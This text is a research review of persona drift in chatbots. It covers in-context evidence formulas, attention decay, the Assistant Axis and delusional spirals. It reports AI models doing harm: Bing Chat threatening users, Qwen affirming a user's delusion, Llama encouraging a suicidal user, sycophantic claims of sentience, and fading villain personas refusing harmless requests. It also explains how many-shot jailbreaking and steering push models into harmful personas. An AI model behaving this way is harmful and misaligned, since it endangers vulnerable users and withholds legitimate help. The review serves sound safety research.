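- b is the starting point, meaning the log odds before any examples. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts by default.
- γ (gamma) sets how strongly the examples count.
- α (alpha) sets how quickly additional examples lose value. At α = 0, the hundredth example would count as much as the first.
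- m is how far the researchers push the model's activations towards the persona, or away from it if m is negative, and a is the effect of each unit of that push.

The probability of the persona is the logistic function of the log odds, 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). Log odds of 0 give a probability of 50%, +3 gives about 95%, and −3 gives about 5%.

The exponent is 1−α because real models don't treat every example as equally informative. For an ideal reasoner with the same assumptions, the total evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found that language models' predictions improve with more examples according to a power law, with diminishing returns. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount of N^(−α), which gives N^(1−α).

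The term a·m comes from activation steering. The researchers averaged the model's activations over answers that matched the persona and over answers that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that they could add to the model's activations in varying amounts, regardless of the text. In the formula, adding it has the same effect as changing the starting odds.

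As a hypothetical example, let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The last column adds a steady push of −1.5 towards the default persona.

| Examples (N) | Log odds without a push | Probability of the persona | Probability with a push of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 18% |
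| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 64 | 6 | 99.8% | 99% |

The first four examples add as much evidence as the next twelve, but they hardly change the behaviour because the persona is so unlikely at the start. Someone who tested this model after four examples would see the usual assistant 95% of the time and might conclude that the model was stable, even though twelve more examples would make the persona appear half the time.

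The midpoint, where the probability reaches 50%, is at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without a push, the midpoint is (6 / 1.5)² = 16. With the push, it is (7.5 / 1.5)² = 25. If better training lowered b from −6 to −12, the midpoint would move to 64. As long as α is below 1 and consistent examples keep coming, any fixed disadvantage only delays the change. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that a long enough context can overcome good post-training.

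### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues built on earlier experiments with many-shot prompting, which fills the context with dozens or hundreds of examples of a behaviour. They used five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say, and the persona's answer was "yes" for half of them. They put up to 128 questions with persona-matching answers into the context, formatted as a chat, then asked a new question and measured the probability the model gave to each answer.

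They ran this on three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 100 random sequences of examples for each setting. The probability of a persona-matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, following the predicted S-shaped curve. Steering shifted the curve left or right, as in the invented case.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data for each model and persona, then predicted the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlations for the other two models were about as high. The formula also predicted the midpoints, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

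These are very good fits for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy because the held-out data came from different steering strengths at the same numbers of examples used to fit the formula. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the formula could forecast a model's behaviour at turn 100 from its first ten turns. The formula also describes averages over 100 sequences, and a single conversation could differ considerably from the average.

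The researchers also tried a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The formula fitted it equally well (0.98), but the model began to match the personas after only a few examples, where the smaller models often needed more. In the formula's terms, a more capable model may extract more evidence from each example. This is only one comparison, between 2024 models far weaker than today's best, and differences in post-training could also explain the result. But it doesn't support the hope that size alone will make models resist this kind of evidence.

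The formula no longer held under very strong steering, and the models' answers drifted towards chance even with many examples in the context. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model.

### From supplied examples to a live conversation

The personas in these experiments are much simpler than Sydney. The model either adopts the persona or doesn't, and researchers test this by asking whether it agrees with a statement, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get ahead. Agreeing with that is quite different from threatening a particular person. Bing Chat moved between affection, hostility and despair, and its users worried about what it would say to them unprompted.

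The experimenters also wrote all the examples, and all of them supported the persona, whereas real conversations are usually mixed. In the derivation of the formula, an example that contradicts the persona counts against it as much as a matching one counts for it. If this also holds for mixed contexts, which Bigelow and colleagues didn't test, ten contradicting examples after the first 36 would lower the probability in the invented case from 95% to about 44%. A shift toward a hostile character could then be reversed. Nardo disagrees, because he holds that one bad reply outweighs any number of good ones.

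In a live conversation, though, the model writes its own examples. A model that starts with a 0.2% probability on the hostile character will almost always reply as the assistant, and each of those replies is evidence for the assistant. A model at 95% will almost always reply as the hostile character and is unlikely to write ten replies as the assistant without help. So if a model's own replies count in the same way as supplied examples, whichever character becomes more probable tends to stay more probable. Ordinary conversations should therefore make the assistant persona more stable, and an unaligned persona needs something to make it probable first, such as a leading question, a web page about Sydney or weak post-training.

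This view fits Bing Chat fairly well. Its post-training was probably weak, so the hostile character started closer to the midpoint, and a search result or an argument about the date could be enough to get it there. The view fits less well with the characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned to their models. Those characters still faded, even though the system prompt and the models' own earlier replies supported them.

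## The view that long conversations wear personas away

The wearing-away explanation is that assigned characters fade because the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation after it grows, so each new message reduces the prompt's influence.

### Eight rounds of self-chat

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how fast personas wore away in the chatbots of the time. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to answer in French and the other to be joyful. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the model answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

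Across 200 of these conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also gradually took on its partner's instructions, which it had never seen and could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues first titled their paper *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* and later replaced "persona" with "instruction". The second term fits better because only one of the five categories in their set of 100 system prompts described a character. The rest covered such things as the language or format of the answers, and a chatbot that stops answering in French may have the same character as before. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that the study's design also makes it hard to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the conversation partner.

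### How attention decay works

Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. Models of this type contain many attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. After t tokens, a head gives token i the weight

αₜ,ᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

where qₜ is a list of d numbers computed from the newest token, kᵢ is a similar list computed from token i, and the sum runs over all t tokens. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight. The weights always add up to one, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it. For a system prompt of s tokens, the prompt's share is

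π(t) = αₜ,₁ + αₜ,₂ + … + αₜ,ₛ

In the simplest version of the idea, every token gets the same attention weight. A 200-token system prompt would then get half the attention in a 400-token context and 5% in a 4,000-token one.

Li and colleagues tracked the share through 12 conversations in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, and showed the result for one of its attention heads. The share stayed nearly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. With equal weights, it would instead have shrunk steadily with every token, whoever wrote it.

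To explain the difference, they proved a theorem about a simplified model. Text that the model generates by itself stays within the narrow region of its internal space that the system prompt's tokens occupy. A user's messages can lie outside this region and enlarge it, so the prompt accounts for a smaller part of it. If real models behave like this, a chatbot talking only to itself would keep its persona, and most of the erosion would come from other people's messages.

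It is less clear that attention decay causes the drift. Li and colleagues say they observed only that the two happen together. They then tried an intervention, split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. At k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its prompt more consistently but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. So attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it, but extra attention might strengthen any instruction, including one that had faded for another reason.

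Li and colleagues also blame persona drift on a mismatch between training and use, since developers trained models on continuing text or on single exchanges and then released them for open-ended conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy makes the drift worse. Training rewards replies that people find agreeable and socially acceptable, which could pull a model away from a hostile persona and back towards the assistant.

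The problem persisted after LLaMA 2. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2026 study in which several kinds of model followed their instructions less as conversations grew longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions.

### A hundred rounds as Lestat or HAL

Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the best evidence that an unpleasant character can wear away. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of the open-weight models Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, HAL 9000 (the spaceship computer that tries to kill its crew), the conceited hunter Gaston and the clueless office manager Michael Scott. The researchers described the character in the system prompt and told the model to stay in role even if asked whether it was an AI.

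Each character went through two kinds of dialogue, both just over 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, favourite book, fears and hopes. In the other, the user's messages came from a collection of real requests to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT logs.

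The researchers wanted to ask the same questions at different points without disturbing the dialogue, so they cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points. A dialogue of 102 rounds, for example, gave histories of 0, 11, 22, 34 rounds and so on, up to 102. They put each history before every test question and had the model answer. Since the questions and the system prompt stayed the same, any consistent change in the answers had to come from the history.

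| Measure | After interview-style talk | After task-oriented talk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character, rated during the dialogue | Fell | Fell further |
| Personality scores | Moved towards the model with no persona | Moved further |
| Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise | Got worse | Got worse, with no significant difference |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | Rose towards the model with no persona | Rose towards the model with no persona |
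| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Did not rise |

The refusal results matter most for unaligned personas. The researchers used 450 test requests, some unsafe and others that only sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start, models playing a character complied with more of the unsafe requests than the same models without one, but the gap narrowed as the dialogue grew. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully with no earlier dialogue, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

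Another language model scored the answers, and this kind of scoring can be unreliable. But one of the researchers checked a sample of 50 refusal judgements by hand and agreed with 98% of them, a much higher rate than on most of the other measures. The trend towards refusing unsafe requests is therefore one of the study's firmer results.

Some of the added caution was misplaced. As a villain persona fades, the model can become too cautious to be useful. When the same Gemma model played the witch Mary Sibley, it at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused to.

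As the characters faded, they sounded more like the plain model. The researchers looked for word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's, such as Gaston's "Magnificent", and found 41% fewer of them by the last round. Phrases typical of the plain model, such as references to itself as an AI, became more common.

Every dialogue fitted within its model's context, so the model could read the system prompt throughout. That rules out the extreme version of the explanation Willison had considered for Bing, in which the rules drop out of the context. Larger models lost less of their characters than smaller ones, though even the largest in the study lost a significant amount. The strongest models of late 2026 may well keep a character for longer.

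### Is it the length or the content?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the persona description until the model's strong default habits take over. Their own data complicate this explanation, because the two kinds of dialogue had different effects even at equal lengths in tokens. If only the amount of text mattered, equal lengths of recipes and interview questions should weaken the persona equally.

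The content of the replies probably explains this. When an interviewer asks Lestat about his fears, the answer adds more text in Lestat's voice to the history. But if a user asks for a shortbread recipe, most of the answer is text that any assistant could have written. As these requests accumulate, the history contains more and more assistant-like text, and the model continues in that style. This is the same accumulated-evidence explanation, except that the evidence now favours the assistant.

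That can't be the full explanation, because the characters also faded in the interviews, where they were repeatedly invited to talk about themselves. On questions about their own lives and expertise, they faded about as much in the interviews as in the task-oriented dialogues. Something besides the content of the conversation weakened them, and the system prompt's declining influence is a reasonable guess.

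The evidence is less clear for longer-term use of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. *RealCompanion* (2026) summarises ANCHOR, a study by Venkit and colleagues that looked for persona collapse and behavioural drift in 2,008 conversations across 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three memory set-ups. The companions averaged only 44.4% on a measure called trajectory accuracy, and they recalled the user's state about as well as random guessing among four options. None of the memory set-ups solved either problem.

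ANCHOR supports the claim that assigned personas are fragile. It is weaker evidence that they erode towards the assistant, since a companion could also score badly by turning into a third character. An average over all conversations also doesn't show whether the companions got worse with time.

### Assigned characters and characters built up in conversation

These results mostly concern a different kind of persona from those involved in entrenchment, so they contradict it less directly than they seem to. Some personas are assigned by an operator, who describes them in the system prompt. Others develop during a conversation, shaped by the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. HAL was assigned in the experiment, whereas the hostile Sydney developed in conversation, since Microsoft's prompt had asked for a positive and helpful search assistant.

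The later conversation was different too. The interviewer asked HAL about his hobbies, and the other users wanted travel plans and gift ideas. Nobody accused him of lying, asked about his dark side or argued with him for ten turns, so he had little reason to do anything sinister and no encouragement when he did. In the Sydney conversations, the users often introduced the conflict or the romance, and the chatbot's replies escalated it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore tested what happens to a villainous persona when users ignore its villainy, which leaves open what happens when users keep provoking it.

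*Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customers, also notes that aligned models tend to return to the assistant's voice when they are given a persona only once, at the start, and nothing in the dialogue reinforces it.

Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul show how much reinforcement can matter. Removing the system prompt is the extreme case of attention decay, yet Paul's persona survived it when a conversation full of his personality came first. When a single automated status check replaced that conversation, the persona failed in all 10 sessions. Raising the number of status checks from one to fifteen didn't make failure more likely, so the outcome in these experiments depended on the content of the history rather than its length. Paul was a friendly character and the histories were short, but the result makes it plausible that a hostile persona could also outlast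 the prompt's influence if the conversation had built it up first.

Roose's account of Bing Chat still doesn't fit the wearing-away explanation well, because a neglected character should have started fading when he changed the subject. One transcript is weak evidence against results from seven models and hundreds of dialogues, but none of those dialogues included a character that had built up over an hour of conversation.

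The two cases also differ in the default behavior that a model returns to when its persona wears away, which is reassuring only if it is good. The 2025 models had thorough post-training, whereas Bing's post-training was probably weak. If so, Microsoft's diagnosis that very long sessions confused the model would fit the wearing-away explanation after all, and the persona that wore away would be the search assistant.

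*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a more general version of this idea. On this view, post-training never fully specifies the assistant, and a model left without a human partner converges on whatever its training reinforced most. For example, if training reinforced flattery more than honesty, a long conversation could wear away the model's persona until it mainly flatters.

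### Fading villains and fading rules

If attention decay can weaken an instruction to be HAL, it can also weaken an instruction not to threaten users, because it doesn't depend on whether the system prompt is good or bad. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason to worry about drift, since a chatbot that follows its safety instructions less closely is easier to talk into misbehaving. The worry is more serious because they also found that a model takes on its partner's instructions. A conversation with an aggressive user could therefore weaken the model's polite persona and give it an aggressive one.

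The outcome should therefore depend on both the prompt and the conversation that follows. The table shows the outcomes one would expect from attention decay in a model with good post-training.

| System prompt | Later conversation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a villain | Neutral | The villain fades and the assistant returns |
| Describes a villain | Plays along with the villain | The conversation may sustain the villain as the prompt weakens |
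| Sets rules of good conduct | Neutral | Little changes where post-training taught the same rules, but rules found only in the prompt may lapse |
| Sets rules of good conduct | Pushes towards misconduct | The rules weaken while the evidence for another character grows |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only the first of these combinations. The last is the closest to Bing Chat's long conversations.

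A prompt can also combine a harmful character with a rule that limits it. Suppose a company's companion app tells the model to play a jealous lover and never to threaten the user. Both instructions lose influence at the same rate. But a user who enjoys the jealousy will keep bringing it up, and each jealous reply gives the model another example to follow, while nobody has any reason to mention the rule about threats. After a hundred turns, the jealousy may be as strong as ever and the rule much weaker, which would make the character more dangerous even though both instructions have faded.

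The obvious remedy is to renew the prompt, but the method matters. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked well, especially late in a conversation. That would renew the jealousy and the rule equally. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system of digital twins in which a separate program rewrites the persona description every ten turns, keeping the character's stable traits and limits and adding beliefs and commitments it has recently expressed. This is a sensible way to keep a well-behaved twin consistent, but it could also make a threat by the jealous lover in turn 38 part of the official description by turn 40.

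## The view that the latest user message sets the character

According to the latest-message explanation, a chatbot's character depends mainly on what the user has just written, so a persona should fade once the user stops encouraging it.

Post-training gives good reason to expect this, since it rewards replies that deal with the user's current request, which is usually in the newest message. The view also explains cases with no history, such as Bing Chat's threat to Marvin von Hagen, which almost certainly came in the first turn. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who measured how close three models were to their assistant persona at every turn of several thousand conversations.

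### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues took their measure from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading and writing text. They built it separately for each model, in five steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, from *editor* and *jester* to *ghost* and *hive*, and had another model write five system prompts for each.
2. They put the same 240 questions to every role under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work.
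3. A separate language model judged how fully each reply played the role, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't play it at all.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies, at a layer in the middle of the model. The result is a vector, a long list of numbers. They averaged fully and partly played replies separately, so one role could have two vectors, and the 275 roles gave between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.
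5. They did the same for 1,200 replies from the model as its ordinary self.

They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the role vectors differed. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first direction had characters like bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the other main ones.

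In these models, characters differ most in how much they resemble the assistant. This could partly reflect the choice of roles, since including many roles like ghost and leviathan alongside ones like consultant would create a strong contrast. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits, they found a similar first direction, running from flippant and bitter to calm and methodical.

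The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference:

v = a − r

where a is the average activation vector of the default assistant and r is the average over all the fully played roles. If a reply has average activations x, its position on the axis is

(x · v) / |v|

A higher number means the reply is closer to the assistant persona. The axis points in roughly the same direction as the first principal component, but Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model.

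The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

### Coding, writing, therapy and philosophy

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had the three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) talk to users simulated by three stronger models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). For each pairing, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subjects (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI), for a total of 3,600 conversations. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic. One was a graduate student who couldn't cope with minor feedback from an advisor, and another was an artist who wanted to speculate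 about how AI systems might categorise the world. The models under test had no system prompt.

The models drifted only slightly from their default in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most when the subject was AI's inner life.

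Conversations on all four subjects had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone can't explain why some drifted and others didn't. Length might matter more in much longer conversations. *ContextEcho* found persona drift in some frontier models during long coding sessions, so coding may keep a model near its default only for a while.

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. Their instructions described the purpose of the role-play as "evoking interesting persona behavior", so they may have pushed harder than ordinary people would. The coding users had the same instructions, though, and their conversations stayed stable.

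A model can also pick up the style of another model it is talking to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates in which models took on their partners' style, some much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Some of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured could therefore be imitation of the simulated user. Imitation is unlikely to explain why drift differed between conversation subjects, because that difference was similar whichever model played the user.

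The tested models were mid-sized rather than frontier models, and none of them used private reasoning. A model that reasons before replying might notice that a conversation has become strange, so these results may not apply to the chatbots most people use in late 2026.

### What the newest message predicts

Lu and colleagues next asked how well a user's message predicts the position of the next reply. For each tested model, they used a small model to convert about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the reply's position from those numbers.

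Lu and colleagues report the results as R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average every time. It was between 0.53 and 0.77, depending on the model, for predictions of the reply's position on the axis, but only 0.10 for predictions of the change from the previous reply's position. They conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the newest message "rather than where it was before".

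The kinds of message that moved the models make this view more convincing. Requests for checklists or edits, technical questions and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant persona. Models moved away from it when users accused them of hiding behind their training, demanded descriptions of their experiences, asked for writing in a specific voice or confided something painful. One simulated user asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. A model can't answer that directly without inventing an inner life, so the request already supplies much of the character, as Kevin Roose's question about a shadow self did.

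The drift can also reverse when the user returns to practical questions. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider-trading tips and moved back towards the assistant persona as the user asked for ordinary explanations.

But the regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because a message about therapy nearly always follows other messages about therapy. The newest message therefore indicates the topic of the whole conversation, and it would predict the model's position even if the earlier messages mostly determined that position.

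An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose each reply moves 20% of the way from the previous reply's position to a target set by the newest message. The target is +10 in coding conversations and −10 in therapy conversations. Half the conversations are about coding and half are about therapy, and all start at +10 and last 15 turns. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point.

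In this example, the subject of the newest message predicts the position with an R² of about 0.83 and the change with an R² of about 0.11. That is close to the published pattern, even though the history matters far more than the newest message. The change is hard to predict because it is small at each turn compared with the random error.

The regression is therefore compatible with the latest-message explanation but can't establish it. A better test would put the same message after different histories.

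### Two conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues also examined individual conversations in which a model drifted into harmful behaviour. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening an AI. Qwen first replied that it wasn't aware in the way the user was, but also that it was "not just pattern matching". The user kept rejecting these hedges and insisted that something more was happening. Later they mentioned that their family was worried about them. By then Qwen was far from its assistant persona, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It then called the user a pioneer.

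In another conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama. The model first described itself as a source of help and information, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". According to Anthropic, Llama gradually took on the role of a romantic companion. The user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and finally that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama failed to recognise this as a possible sign of suicidal intent and encouraged them.

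The same pattern appears in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. As with Bing Chat, long conversations may produce such messages, or such messages may keep people talking.

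### Mirroring and sycophancy

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides useful terms for what the models were doing. Mirroring means reflecting another person's views, values, self-image or style, and sycophancy is excessive mirroring. It takes two forms. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval or flattery, and perspective sycophancy is excessive adoption of the user's point of view.

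Both forms fit the awakening-AI conversation. The user thought the AI was becoming conscious, and Qwen began to describe itself that way. The user also wanted to hear that their relatives were wrong, and Qwen told them so. In the conversation with Llama, the user offered an exclusive relationship and the model accepted it. The user messages became more extreme, so a model that simply gave the user what they asked for in the newest message would have behaved in much the same way at each step.

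Both models replied more sensibly to the same messages when the researchers kept the models' activations within a normal range on the axis, so how readily a model mirrors its user depends on the model as well as the messages.

Mirroring the user doesn't explain every unaligned persona. In the dispute about the *Avatar* film, the user became more conciliatory while Bing Chat became more hostile. Bing Chat also denied that the year was 2023, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the user.

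Mirroring may also depend on more than the newest message. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people, an average of 90 queries per person. They gave several models the same requests for personal advice, with and without this material in the context, and checked whether the replies suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong. Adding a summary of the user's earlier conversations to the context raised agreement sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change it significantly for GPT-5.1.

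Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was synthetic. There was no real person to mirror, so some other property of the longer context must have caused the increase.

In a second test, participants rated how well political explanations reflected their own views. Including their conversations in the context raised these ratings only when the model could infer those views accurately. A model needs information about a user before it can mirror them, and much of that information comes from earlier messages.

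### How the replies shape the next message

Even if a model responded only to the newest message, its earlier replies would still matter because they influence what the user writes next. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation before it. For example, Qwen's reply that it was more than pattern matching gave the user a claim they could develop in later messages.

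Suppose a chatbot ignores everything except the newest message and replies with 10% more intensity, and the user then writes something 10% more intense than the reply. Each turn multiplies the intensity by 1.21, so after ten turns it is about 6.7 times as high. If the chatbot instead replies with 20% less intensity and the user still adds 10%, each turn multiplies the intensity by 0.88, and after ten turns it has fallen to a little over a quarter of its starting level. Even when the chatbot uses only the latest message, a small difference in how it responds determines whether the conversation escalates or calms down.

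A character set by the latest user message would seem entrenched as long as the user kept prompting it, but it would disappear when they changed the subject. If the chatbot's own earlier replies also directly influence the character, it should persist after the subject changes.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences with chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs were largely the same as those in the study of delusional spirals. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion raises the log odds that later messages will too, by an amount that shrinks with each turn.

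| Influence | Initial strength (log odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average strength across the conversations (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The latest-message explanation is right about the immediate effect. A delusional message from the user initially influences the chatbot more than four times as strongly as one of the chatbot's own, but after little more than one turn the chatbot's own message has the larger effect. Chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3%, so their influence on themselves had more chances to build up. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbots' influence on themselves was the strongest of the four influences measured.

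The data also support the idea of a loop. The statistical model fitted significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

These estimates come from the order of messages, not from an experiment, so something else could explain part of the pattern. For example, a user might keep asking about a supposed discovery without endorsing it again. Each question would prompt another delusional reply, but the statistical model would attribute that reply to the chatbot's earlier ones. The 19 people had also suffered unusually severe episodes, so the balance of influences may be different in ordinary conversations.

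### The same message after a longer history

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models answered identical test questions differently as the dialogues grew. This counts against the strict version of the view, in which only the latest message matters and a model would answer it the same way after any history.

Lu and colleagues also found a link between one turn and the next. They assigned a model a role, asked it a harmless question and then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the role instructions were still in the context at the second turn, so they could have influenced both replies.

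In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the conversations at issue. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's real chat logs and had newer models answer each user message in turn. The models always received the original conversation up to that point, without their own earlier answers, so they couldn't change what the user wrote next. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, adding more of the original conversation before each excerpt.

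With only the excerpt in its context, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate rose to 41.1%. The loop between user and chatbot can't explain this increase, because the user's messages were fixed in advance.

The self-harm excerpts came from only six people, and the two rates don't cover exactly the same messages, since many excerpts had fewer than 350 messages before them. But Moore and colleagues also found that every 100 added messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or similarly attached replies by about 6. These estimates account for how often the earlier chatbot messages showed the same behaviour. There was no clear change in sycophancy.

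Reasoning didn't do much to prevent harmful replies. In a separate comparison using only the short excerpts, GPT-5.4 gave slightly fewer delusional replies with high reasoning effort, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. One possible reason is that a model can use its reasoning to justify a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, as Qwen 3.5 often did. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had made it alive.

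## What does the strengthening: length, examples or the model's own replies

GPT-5.4 gave harmful replies more often when Moore and colleagues added up to 350 earlier messages to its context. The added messages made the context longer, contained examples of a chatbot encouraging delusions, and presented those examples as the model's own earlier replies. Any of these three changes could have caused the increase.

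The three explanations of entrenchment differ on whether length, examples or the model's own replies should strengthen a persona. If context accumulates as evidence, examples of the character should strengthen it, the model's own replies should matter because they are examples, and neutral text should have no effect. If long conversations weaken the system prompt's influence, any kind of text should have an effect. If the latest message sets the character, the earlier text should matter little as long as that message stays the same.

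### Many examples of the same behaviour

Many-shot prompting gives the clearest evidence about examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) filled models' contexts with invented dialogues in which an assistant behaved badly, then asked a new question. Two of its tests came close to measuring an unaligned persona. One asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and the other asked harmless questions to see whether the model would answer with insults. Claude 2.0 behaved normally after five examples and misbehaved consistently after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models in the study misbehave, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

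These models are long out of date, and Anthropic warned other developers before it published the results. The shape of the curve is still informative. The probability P of the unwanted answer after n examples followed a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side, averaged over many questions, is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. C sets the starting level, and α sets how quickly the examples take effect. If K is above 0, the probability levels off before it reaches 100%.

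In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, if α is 0.5 and K is 0, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side, whether the number goes from 1 to 4 or from 64 to 256. Each new example therefore has a smaller effect than the one before, but the effect never reaches zero.

Safety training could shift such a curve by raising C, so that the bad behaviour starts out less likely, or flatten it by lowering α, so that examples have less effect. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two.

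| Examples | Before training (C = 4, α = 0.5) | Shifted (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Flattened (C = 4, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

After a shift, it takes four times as many examples to reach any given probability, which helps a lot in a short conversation but much less in a very long one. After a flattening, the number of examples needed is squared, so 64 becomes 4,096.

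Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly shifted the curve, making the bad behaviour less likely without examples but not reducing α. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they flattened the curve with training aimed at this particular pattern. The replication isn't fully independent, since Panickssery had worked on the original study.

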